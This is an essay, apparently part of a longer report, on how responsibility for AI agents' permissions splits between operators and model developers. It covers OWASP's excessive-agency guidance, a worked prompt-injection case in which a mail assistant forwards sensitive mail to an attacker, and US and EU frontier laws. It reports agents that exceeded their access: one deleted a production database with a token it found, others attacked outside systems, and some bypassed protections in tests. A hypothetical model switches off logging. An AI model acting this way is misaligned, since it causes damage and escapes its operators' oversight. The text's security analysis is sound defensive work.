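# Who answers for an AI agent's permissions: operators or model developers

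## Who sets an agent's permissions, and where

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, acts through other software, looks at the result and decides what to do next. What it can do depends on much more than the model. For example, an agent can delete a customer record only if someone has connected it to the database and given it an account with permission to delete records. Several companies usually share these decisions, and how they divide them varies from agent to agent.

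People who write about limiting agents have mostly addressed two audiences. Security practitioners write for whoever hands out tools and credentials. A credential is the key, token or account an agent uses to prove to another system that it may act. These practitioners advise least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the access its task requires. Legislators who write frontier rules place duties on the developers of the most capable models, who often never see the database or account an agent uses. Anthropic, which trains such models, acknowledged in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that most policy conversation centres on the model, and called this understandable because the core capabilities come from there. But an attacker can still exploit a well-trained model through badly configured instructions or a tool that allows too much.

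### The parties and the layers

The model developer trains and releases the model. An agent platform provider supplies the software or hosted service that others use to build and run agents. The application builder designs a particular agent and connects its tools, and the deploying organisation uses that agent in its own work. The application builder and the deploying organisation are both operators, because they decide what the agent can access. The user is the person who gives the agent a task. One company can hold several roles. For example, a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both application builder and deploying organisation, and a model developer that sells an agent is also an operator.

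The service that the agent accesses, such as a mail provider, also helps determine what the agent can do, and using other companies' tools involves still more parties. Builders often connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard created by Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools and data. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes a typical connection as a user, a host application, one or more clients, tool servers and authorisation servers, and the databases or services behind them, possibly in different organisations. The MCP specification makes authorisation optional, so a builder cannot assume that a tool server checks who is calling.

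Anthropic divides an agent into four layers. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness holds the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, such as an instruction to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the services the model can use; without them, an expenses agent can read a receipt but not file it. The environment covers where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can access there, so the same agent has different access on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone.

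Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University, defines the harness more broadly. The eight layers Liu identifies include the inventory of tools, the scope of credentials and the conditions under which a proposed action may be carried out. This definition is more useful for assigning responsibility because it includes the software that executes and checks tool calls. These checks act on the call itself, so they do not depend on the model following instructions.

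### One request through a mail assistant

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks for language-model applications, gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's incoming mail. The assistant needs to read messages, but the mail connector its builder picked can also send them, which nobody wanted. An attacker mails the user a message containing hidden instructions, a trick known as prompt injection. The model follows the instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive material and forwards it to the attacker. Somebody could have prevented this, or at least made it less likely, at six points between the user's first click and the outgoing message.

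**Consent.** Before the assistant can read anything, the user has to connect a mailbox. The builder chooses which scopes, or named levels of access such as reading or sending, to request, and the user approves or declines. Google advises builders of Gmail apps to choose the narrowest scope possible. If the builder requests only the read-only scope, the assistant cannot send mail. The user can also prevent sending by declining a request for it, but the user did not write that request and sees it just when they want the product to work.

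Google can also intervene, because it verifies apps that request sensitive or restricted access. Under its *Restricted scope verification* rules, for example, an app that only sends the occasional message should not request full mailbox access. However, Google's review tiers don't match the danger in OWASP's example very well. Google puts the read-only scope in its most heavily reviewed class and the send scope one class below, so a summariser that adds sending to reading faces no higher tier of review. In a workplace, an administrator may decide instead. Microsoft lets individual users approve an app that reads or sends their own mail, but it requires an administrator's consent for an app that works across every mailbox with no user signed in. The administrator can then confine that app to particular mailboxes.

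Once the user agrees, the mail service's authorisation server issues an access token, which the assistant presents with its requests so that the user never has to share a password. IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft standard, describes this procedure. The token carries the scopes the user approved, chosen from those the mail service had already defined. Those definitions can limit how narrowly a builder can restrict the assistant. Suppose the assistant should also draft replies for the user to check and send by hand. Microsoft offers a permission to create, read, update and delete mail, but not send it. In Gmail, every scope that covers drafts also covers sending, so the builder has to accept a token that can send and prevent the assistant from sending by some other means.

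Next, the builder tells the model which tools it has. According to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application sends the model a list of functions with the prompt, including each function's name, description and arguments. The builder could leave the send function off the list or, as OWASP recommends, use a connector that has no send function. The company that wrote the connector could have published a read-only version.

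The model reads the poisoned message and proposes an action by returning a function call, which is only a function's name and some arguments. Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. The model developer's training affects the outcome at this stage, and can make forwarding the mail rare but not impossible. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injected instructions, monitors live traffic for attacks and has outside testers attack its systems, but it still tells customers that these safeguards together are not a guarantee.

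**Execution.** The harness now either carries out the call or does not. In OpenAI's design, the model returns a call and the builder's code executes it. Whoever writes that code can discard any call to the send function, restrict the recipients, or hold each message until the user presses send. Holding messages for approval is probably the least dependable of these, since Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated requests.

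**Acceptance.** The request reaches the mail service together with the token. If the token lacks a scope for sending, Gmail rejects the request. Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference*, a mail-integration vendor's guide for its customers, gives the response as error 403, insufficient authentication scopes. Gmail rejects the request regardless of what the model proposed or the harness allowed, which is why OWASP wants builders to have the receiving system decide what an agent may do instead of relying on the model's judgement. If the token does allow sending, though, the forwarded message looks like any other to the mail service, because nothing in the request shows that the user asked only for summaries.

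The builder is involved at three of these points and could easily have removed the assistant's ability to send mail at any of them. The model developer is involved at only one, where it could have offered a partial remedy. For an assistant with a single narrow task, this is a strong reason to hold the builder responsible. That reason is weaker when the task requires the dangerous permission. An assistant that answers mail has to be able to send it, so safety depends far more on whether the model can distinguish the user's wishes from an attacker's.

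### What counts as a permission

People use the word "permission" for technical access, for authorisation, and for what a model is trained to do or refuse. These differed in the mail assistant. The token and the connector gave it the technical access to send mail. It had no authorisation to do so, because neither the user nor the builder had ever decided that it should. The model's training was supposed to make it refuse. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, which describes the gap between technical access and authorisation.

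An operator who writes "never send mail" into an agent's instructions states what it authorises but does not change what the agent can technically do. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that Claude Code enforces the permission rules, while instructions only shape what the model tries to do. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view, while a rule that denies one use of a tool leaves the tool in view and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

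Slides from a UT Austin course distinguish between what an agent can access and when it must ask a person for approval. The operating system can enforce limits on file and network access even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. An approval step leaves the access in place, but a person grants or refuses authorisation at the moment of use.

Even a technical limit may leave an agent with access that its operator believes is blocked. Anthropic warns that a rule against a shell command matches the text of the command as the model usually writes it and is not a security boundary around the program. For example, a rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, misses the same command with an extra option before "push". The University of Vermont similarly warns its staff that Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in file tools or through the command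 line, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

Strictly, a permission is what an agent is technically able and authorised to do in another system. A trained refusal is a tendency of the model, not a permission. It matters to the question of who should answer for an agent mainly because it is the part that the model developer shapes directly, whoever runs the agent.

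### Four arrangements

A model developer is involved in more or fewer of the other decisions depending on how the operator gets access to the model. Most agents use one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who supplies the harness | Who chooses tools and credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) An operator calls a hosted model through an interface | Model developer or a cloud host | Operator | Operator |
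| (b) An operator configures an agent on a managed platform | Platform provider or model developer | Platform provider | Operator, within the platform's settings |
| (c) An operator runs an open-weight model itself | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| (d) The model developer runs its own agent, internally or as a product | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer internally; largely the customer for a product |

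The mail assistant as described above falls under arrangement (a). When the developer hosts the model, the list of functions and the proposed call both pass through its servers, so the developer could in principle notice that a summariser has a send function. The operator's application holds both the token and the code that acts on the call.

Arrangement (b) moves the harness to the platform. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes its Managed Agents service, in which customers define the task, tools and guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent, keeping the space where code executes separate from the customer's credentials. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, customers can set each tool to run automatically, wait for approval, or be evaluated call by call on Anthropic's server. The last setting is off by default. When it is on, the server can deny a call that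 it rates as high-risk, and the customer's software cannot override the denial. These policies do not apply to custom tools, which run in the customer's own application. An operator that writes its own send function on this platform is therefore in the same position as in arrangement (a) for that function.

Platform providers also choose the defaults, which set permissions for every operator who doesn't change them. On Anthropic's service, the built-in tools run without confirmation unless the operator changes the setting, while tools from outside servers wait for approval. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, released a stricter product in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools, for which a company's security staff can write rules without changing the agent's code. AWS says that once an operator attaches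 a policy, the gateway blocks every tool call that no rule allows, but it can do so only for traffic that the operator routes through it.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. In arrangement (c), the developer's influence ends with the release. The developer receives no function lists or proposed calls and has no service to withdraw. Liu lists the choice between local and hosted models among the ordinary design decisions of whoever sets up a harness, along with rate limits and key management, but this choice also determines whether the model developer can observe or stop anything the agent does.

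In arrangement (d), the model developer is also an operator. When it runs an agent on its own internal systems, it makes every decision about the agent's access except those made by outside services. When it sells the agent, the customer makes some of these decisions. Users of Claude's apps can set each action to run freely, require approval or not run at all. An organisation that uses Claude Code can disable the mode that skips permission prompts and lock that setting so that its staff cannot turn the mode back on. The customer also chooses the laptop, network and accounts, and Anthropic may not know whether the folder an employee opens contains draft slides or payroll records.

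## The case for regulating operators

The case for making operators answer for an agent's permissions starts with their knowledge of their own data. Unlike a model developer, an operator can tell draft slides from payroll records, so it is better placed to decide which of them an agent should read. Security practitioners have developed this case in the most detail, mainly through the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of common software risks.

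### What OWASP asks for, and from whom

According to OWASP, excessive agency typically has one or more of three causes. Functionality is excessive when an agent's tools can do more than the task requires. For example, a builder who wants an agent to read documents may pick a third-party connector that can also modify and delete them. A builder may also try out a plug-in, replace it with a better one and forget to disconnect it. Permissions are excessive when the account behind a tool has more rights than the tool needs. For example, a tool that should open one user's files may connect through a privileged account that can open everyone's. Autonomy is excessive when an agent can take a drastic step, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone's confirmation.

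OWASP defines the vulnerability as one that allows damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause may be a fabricated answer, a poor model, or an attacker who reached the model through an injected instruction, a compromised tool or another agent. In every case, the fault OWASP wants fixed is that the application gave the model's output more power than the task needed.

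This OWASP definition covers the part of the problem that an application can fix. It does not assign blame or clear model developers of responsibility for the rest. The same list has separate entries for prompt injection, poisoned training data and misinformation, which deal with weaknesses in models themselves.

OWASP addresses its remedies to "developers", meaning application builders, not the companies that train models. It does not name who must carry out each remedy, but this is usually clear.

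| OWASP's measure | Example | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Connect only the tools the agent needs | No web-fetching tool for an agent that never needs the web | Application builder |
| Keep each tool to the functions it needs | A tool that writes one file, in place of one that runs any shell command | Application builder or the tool's author |
| Give each tool's account minimal rights | Read access to a single table of products | Whoever administers the account, usually an operator |
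| Act with the rights of the user concerned | The user signs in, and the agent gets only that user's access | Application builder |
| Require approval for high-impact actions | The user confirms a social media post before it goes out | Application builder or the receiving service |
| Check every request in the receiving system | The database refuses a deletion that its rules don't allow | Owner of the receiving system |
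| Log activity and limit its rate | A cap on messages per hour, which reduces damage but does not prevent it | Application builder and the receiving service |

None of these measures requires the model developer's help, unless the developer also runs the agent or writes the tool. Several do require help from someone other than the operator, particularly the check in the receiving system. OWASP asks for "complete mediation" there, meaning that the system tests every request against its security policy.

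A receiving system can only check the information it has, though. It can identify the calling account and that account's rights, but often not what kind of software is calling or for whom. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports a finding by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. If the system cannot recognise the agent, the limit has to be set in the credential, which the operator usually chooses.

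Google gives much the same advice to phone app developers. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* assigns every mitigation to them. It advises them to supply few tools, prefer single-purpose ones, use the individual user's rights, ask before risky actions and have the app's backend check each request. It also asks them to limit the app's Android permissions to those its model-triggered functions require, because an attacker who steers the model can use whatever the app can, including text messages and in-app purchases. Google trains models too, so it is a model developer advising its customers to plan for models being tricked. The advice is sound, but it leaves the work to those customers.

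### The 2026 ranking

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's list, published on August 3, 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection stayed first and the disclosure of sensitive information second, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. One other entry, unbounded consumption, climbed further, from tenth to sixth. It covers applications that let users or attackers run up unlimited computing costs.

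This was the first edition in which OWASP tested practitioners' opinions against a large body of incidents. Cyber Security News reports that the project team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, and that 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. The team then weighted the practitioners' vote at roughly 75% and the incidents at 25%.

With those weights, the ranking mostly reflects what practitioners fear rather than recorded incidents. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be true, but it is hard to test, and the same reasoning could be used to excuse almost any gap between opinion and evidence.

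Excessive agency has better support. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* reports that the vote and the incidents both supported ranking it higher. In OWASP (2026), the project's September announcement, Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for agents, called it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly. Invicti, another security vendor, finds full agreement only on the disclosure of sensitive information. None of the three says where excessive agency would have ranked on incidents alone, so the incidents support its rise but not necessarily its third place.

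Even if the third-place ranking were firm, it would not settle who should answer for permissions. OWASP ranks application risks for the people who build and protect the software, and does not assess whether a better model would have prevented the same incidents. When an agent with too much access obeys an injected instruction, its access and its obedience both contribute to the harm.

The new edition is more useful as a statement of what experienced practitioners think works. Even for prompt injection, which exploits the way models read text, OWASP thinks the most effective approach is to assume the attack will eventually succeed and design the surrounding system accordingly. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the same announcement that security has to assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can access and do. OWASP has also taken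 over a donated Agent Control Standard, meant to extend its guidance to enforcement while an agent runs.

### What regulators have said

Public authorities have started to give similar advice. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* reports that US and allied cyber agencies recommend that organisations adopting agents use least privilege, close monitoring, phased deployment and human approval for high-risk actions. Like OWASP's guidance, this advice is not binding. Statements from the UK, Singapore and the US are closer to binding law, though to widely varying degrees.

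Singapore's framework is the most clearly aimed at operators. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the country's digital ministry, describes it as guidance to organisations on deploying agents responsibly. The first of its four steps is to assess risks and limit agents' powers, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework covers every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from someone else. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Any penalty would therefore come from other laws.

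In the UK, the regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On October 30, 2026, they issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as an outline of how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to these agents. In a letter to ministers dated November 16, DRCF (2026) then set out expectations for firms that bring personal agents to market. Such a firm may well be a model developer selling its own agent, so the British position concerns a company's role in supplying the agent more than the type of company.

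Neither text creates a new duty. Rijo (2026) points out in *DRCF* that the forum cannot even break a deadlock between its own members. The binding duties come from the laws that each regulator already enforces, and data protection law has the clearest bearing on permissions. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) writes, in its account of a paper the forum published in the spring, that agents, like employees, should have access on a need-to-know basis to comply with the UK GDPR's principles of data minimisation and data protection by design. The UK GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a company's internal agent, the controller will usually be the company that deploys it.

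The Financial Conduct Authority's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) adds expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop and deploy agents. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported that the regulator believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and that it gave firms examples of good and poor practice. The FCA can discipline the firms it authorises if they break its rules, but a software company that needs no authorisation is mostly outside those powers.

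The American contribution comes from remarks by Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He told a Reuters event on September 25, 2026 that when a tool has done what someone told it to do, people do not ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, reads this as a warning to companies that they are responsible for their agents' actions. The remarks also fit Ferguson's earlier position as a commissioner, when he dissented from the FTC's decision to penalise Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. The FTC later vacated the order.

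Ferguson was talking about model developers, so his suggestion does not show that the FTC wants operators to answer and developers to be left alone. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, he suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable when those tests result in hacks. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and code. Within a week the FTC was preparing to demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that investigates such incidents for them. It was the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue agents.

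The principle still supports the case for regulating operators, because a model developer that runs its own agent in a test is that agent's operator. It doesn't support the idea that the operator is always someone other than the developer. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) observes that the remarks are not binding. Companies must, however, follow the statute the FTC enforces, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

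### The argument from context and credentials

Whether a permission is excessive depends on what the agent is for. Access to every customer's payment history is excessive for an agent that books meetings but may be essential for one that investigates fraud. A model developer sells the same model for both jobs and usually can't reliably tell which one a customer has in mind. The operator knows because it chose the job. Hennis lists what follows from that choice: the tasks the agent receives, the systems and credentials it can reach, who approved them and who was watching. All of this is in the operator's configuration and procedures, not in the developer's code.

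The operator can also act on what it knows, because it holds the credential or can ask for a different one. For a single fixed task, a narrow credential takes little more work to set up than a broad one. Giving an account read access to one table, for example, is about as much work as giving it access to the whole database. By contrast, training a model never to delete the wrong record is a research problem, and even a 99.9% success rate leaves failures when an agent makes thousands of calls a day.

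The strongest part of the argument is that a narrow credential works whatever the model does. It protects against both injected instructions and honest mistakes. It continues to work when the operator switches to another company's model, when the developer releases an update that behaves differently, or when somebody has stripped the safety training from an open-weight model. It also protects against failures that nobody has thought of yet, which testing cannot promise to do. A regulator that could impose only one duty would get a lot of protection from this one while imposing a modest burden.

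Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion using Promise Theory, an approach to systems made of independent parts. Its central rule is that no part can make promises on behalf of another. It follows that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. However inappropriate a model's reply is, the agent's integrator does not have to act on it, so the integrator answers for the result and the agent's owner has ultimate responsibility.

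Burgess's principle fits the way a harness works, but it is too strong to settle who should carry a legal duty. Burgess applies it to every link in the chain, so the model is responsible for accepting the prompt, the tool for allowing access, and the end user for choosing to use the service. Consumers would then be answerable for systems they cannot inspect. An integrator may also be free to refuse a reply without being able to recognise a bad one, and if its agent makes thousands of calls, it cannot examine each of them. Burgess accepts that negligence elsewhere in the chain could shift the balance of blame.

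The argument from credentials also has limits, because some jobs, like answering mail, require the dangerous permission. Hennis describes a sales team that asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent merges two that were not duplicates and erases a customer's history. A read-only credential would not have helped, because the job was to change records. The team could have reviewed each merge, or kept a copy that allowed it to undo one. Still, only the operator can do either of these things, though both require more effort than a narrow credential and depend on people paying attention.

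An operator also has to know which credentials its agent can reach. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, found a token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database (Brinsa, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, 2026). The company could have prevented this by not leaving the token there. But limiting an agent's credentials takes more work than it first seems, because the operator has to find every credential the agent might find.

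### Objections

**Operators are numerous, and many know little about security.** A handful of companies train the leading models, while any business with a subscription can run an agent. Arkose Labs surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026 and found that 97% expected a serious security or fraud incident involving an agent within a year. On average they spent 6% of their security budgets on the risk, and only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident, according to Stojan. Arkose sells products for this problem, so it has a reason to publicise it. But its respondents work for enterprises, and smaller businesses are probably less prepared. Firms told the UK's DRCF that privacy requirements take a long time to navigate, and that startups and sole traders in particular need guidance.

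Defenders of the operator's duty can reply that the law already regulates very many unskilled parties. Data protection law, for example, applies to sole traders as well as banks. If the duty moved to the model developer, the developer still would not know what the agent was for. An operator without security staff can buy a product that is restrictive by default, such as the AWS gateway that blocks every tool call unless a rule allows it.

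This reply is partly right, but it works only if someone else has built the restrictive product. A business that cannot judge an agent's permissions is probably not much better at judging a platform's defaults. The more operators depend on defaults, the stronger the case for placing a duty on whoever sets them.

**An operator may be unable to narrow a tool that somebody else made.** OWASP's example of excessive functionality is a third-party connector that can delete documents when the builder only wanted to read them. The builder may have no way to remove the delete function.

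The builder can often work around this. It can connect the tool through a read-only account, so that the delete function exists but fails whenever the agent calls it. It can also put its own code in front of the connector and pass on only the calls it wants, or choose another connector. These remedies are not enough when the service itself offers only broad permissions, as Gmail does by combining the right to draft a message with the right to send it. The operator can then accept the extra permission and control its use in the harness, or go without the feature.

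Supporters of regulating operators would say that operators should sometimes go without an agent, and that a legal duty would give them a reason to demand agents with narrower permissions. A large bank could probably get its suppliers to change their products that way. A shop with four employees could not, so it would depend on its supplier to meet the duty, even though the supplier had no duty of its own.

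**Guidance without penalties does not regulate anyone.** The most serious objection to the case is that most of the texts that make operators responsible for permissions are currently voluntary. No authority can fine a company for departing from OWASP's list or Singapore's framework, and Google's advice to Android developers is not binding either. Frontier rules, by contrast, specify which companies they bind and set penalties for violations. Even if those rules target the wrong companies, they may change behaviour more than well-targeted voluntary guidance does.

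Existing law already applies to operators. In October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said that the autonomy of agents "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). An organisation that deploys an agent with needless access to personal data may already be breaking the law, and people harmed by an agent can sue the organisation that deployed it.

But general law leaves gaps. Data protection law covers personal data, so it offers little protection when an agent deletes a company's own designs. Consumer law usually applies after someone has been harmed, while least privilege is meant to prevent harm. An operator also can't easily tell from a principle such as data minimisation whether a particular credential is too broad.

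Regulators have not started with ordinary operators either. The ICO questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about agents that had bypassed protections and reached outside systems in tests. The FTC also began with the leading laboratories. That makes sense because the known incidents happened there, and those companies were running the agents themselves. But a retailer with an over-privileged customer service agent has seen little sign so far that anyone will check the agent's permissions.

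A regulator could close part of this gap by putting the duty in writing. The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence in October to inform guidance and a statutory code on agentic AI. If the code defined need-to-know access for an agent, operators could check their credentials against it before anything went wrong, and the regulator could ask any operator that hadn't checked to explain why.

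## The case for regulating model developers

California, New York and Illinois have already passed rules that put duties on developers of frontier models, and the EU has a code of practice for the same small group of companies. These rules are aimed mostly at catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, rather than at mail assistants with too many permissions. But a model can escape its developer's control only through access that somebody gave it or failed to block, so it is fair to ask whether any of these rules limits that access.

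The case for regulating model developers is that they can change a model in ways operators mostly can't, and that there are few of them.

### How frontier rules choose their companies

One reason legislators favor computing power as a test is that a company can tell before it trains a model whether a law will cover it. In all three states, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer, or a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York at first also required a training cost above $100 million, but it switched to California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

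Computing power is used here as a proxy for capability, and revenue as a proxy for the ability to bear the cost of compliance. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But it presumes that a model qualifies once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, so it also relies heavily on computing power.

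None of these tests depends on what anyone connects to the model. They cover a frontier model that only writes poems but not a smaller one that has the administrator's password for a hospital. California's legislators knew that their test was incomplete. In their findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they accept that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

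From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a law covers a particular company. A test based on computing power meets that standard fairly well, but one based on an agent's credentials would do badly because an operator can change them in an afternoon.

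### What the three states require

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, and much of their wording is identical.

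| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statement from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
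| Deadline if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

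In each state, a large frontier developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and protects the model's files from theft. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and, usually every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Smaller frontier developers must publish a shorter report and disclose incidents, but the main penalty clauses cover only large developers.

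The threshold for "catastrophic" is high. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, two of which describe agents fairly well: carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 does not limit the tools or credentials an agent may hold. It comes closest where it requires the developer's framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer using its own model internally is also the operator, so it controls the agent's access. But the statute only requires the developer to describe how it approaches the risk, and the developer can choose narrow credentials, close monitoring, better training or some mixture.

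A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, so the commitments it chooses to include are binding. If its framework promised that internal agents would never hold credentials for the servers storing the company's models, an agent with such a credential would put the company in violation. A competitor that had made no such promise could lawfully give its agents the same credential, at least under this statute.

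Much therefore depends on what companies write in their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries, partly because new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold companies to account.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same list of topics for the framework, though it requires the developer to describe them "in detail". It also doesn't limit permissions. The new office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could perhaps make developers disclose more about their agents' access, but this is still only a power over disclosure.

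New York also included a clause stating that the act does not stop a large developer from arguing that another person or factor is responsible for a harm. In a dispute about an agent, the developer would most obviously blame the operator who supplied the credential.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is no closer to a permission rule, but it adds a way to check what developers write. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require this. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. An auditor could also compare the access internal agents have with what the developer's framework promises, but only if the framework includes promises about those agents.

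These requirements all concern the developer's own conduct. In the three statutes, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, which is almost the opposite of what EU law means by a deployer. A company that connects a frontier model to its payroll system is not deploying it in the American sense and has no duties under the statutes.

Most agent failures would also fall below the reporting threshold. Reportable incidents generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The mail assistant that forwards an inbox to an attacker would not qualify, nor would the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database.

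The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This loophole is probably small, even though every agent combines a model with other software. When a model chooses the harmful action, a developer would struggle to show that the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion fits better where the other software would have caused the damage anyway.

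### The EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) deals with agents more fully. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The code is voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting explain in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Developers can use it to show how they comply with the Act's mandatory duties.

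According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer identifies a model's risks before a major decision, such as releasing the model in the EU or updating it significantly. It estimates how likely and how severe the risks are and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it applies mitigations and reassesses the model until every risk is acceptable. The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, even if it considers loss of control far-fetched.

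The code also requires developers to consider a model's affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, including its access to tools and the degree of human oversight. Their evaluations should match the expected conditions of use, with equivalent tools and scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent). A developer that tested a model only as a chatbot would learn very little about how it behaves with a command line and a browser.

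Suppose a developer runs such a test and finds that, once in a hundred attempts, the model switches off the logging on its own machine to finish a task faster. The developer has to decide whether that is acceptable, using the criteria in its own framework. If it isn't, the developer can try to reduce the risk. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists example mitigations, including cleaning the training data, changing the model's behaviour, releasing the model in stages and offering other companies tools to reduce the risk. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

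Any of these might make the model safer, but none requires a customer to remove an agent's command-line access. The chapter covers models and "not AI systems", although developers are still expected to consider the software that others will build the model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. A developer could follow the code and still sell access to a business that gives its agent every available permission.

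### Proposals that go further

Some developers want stricter rules for themselves. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the frameworks and model reports that California and New York require, and would add regular reports on a developer's overall risk and published reviews by an independent evaluator. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

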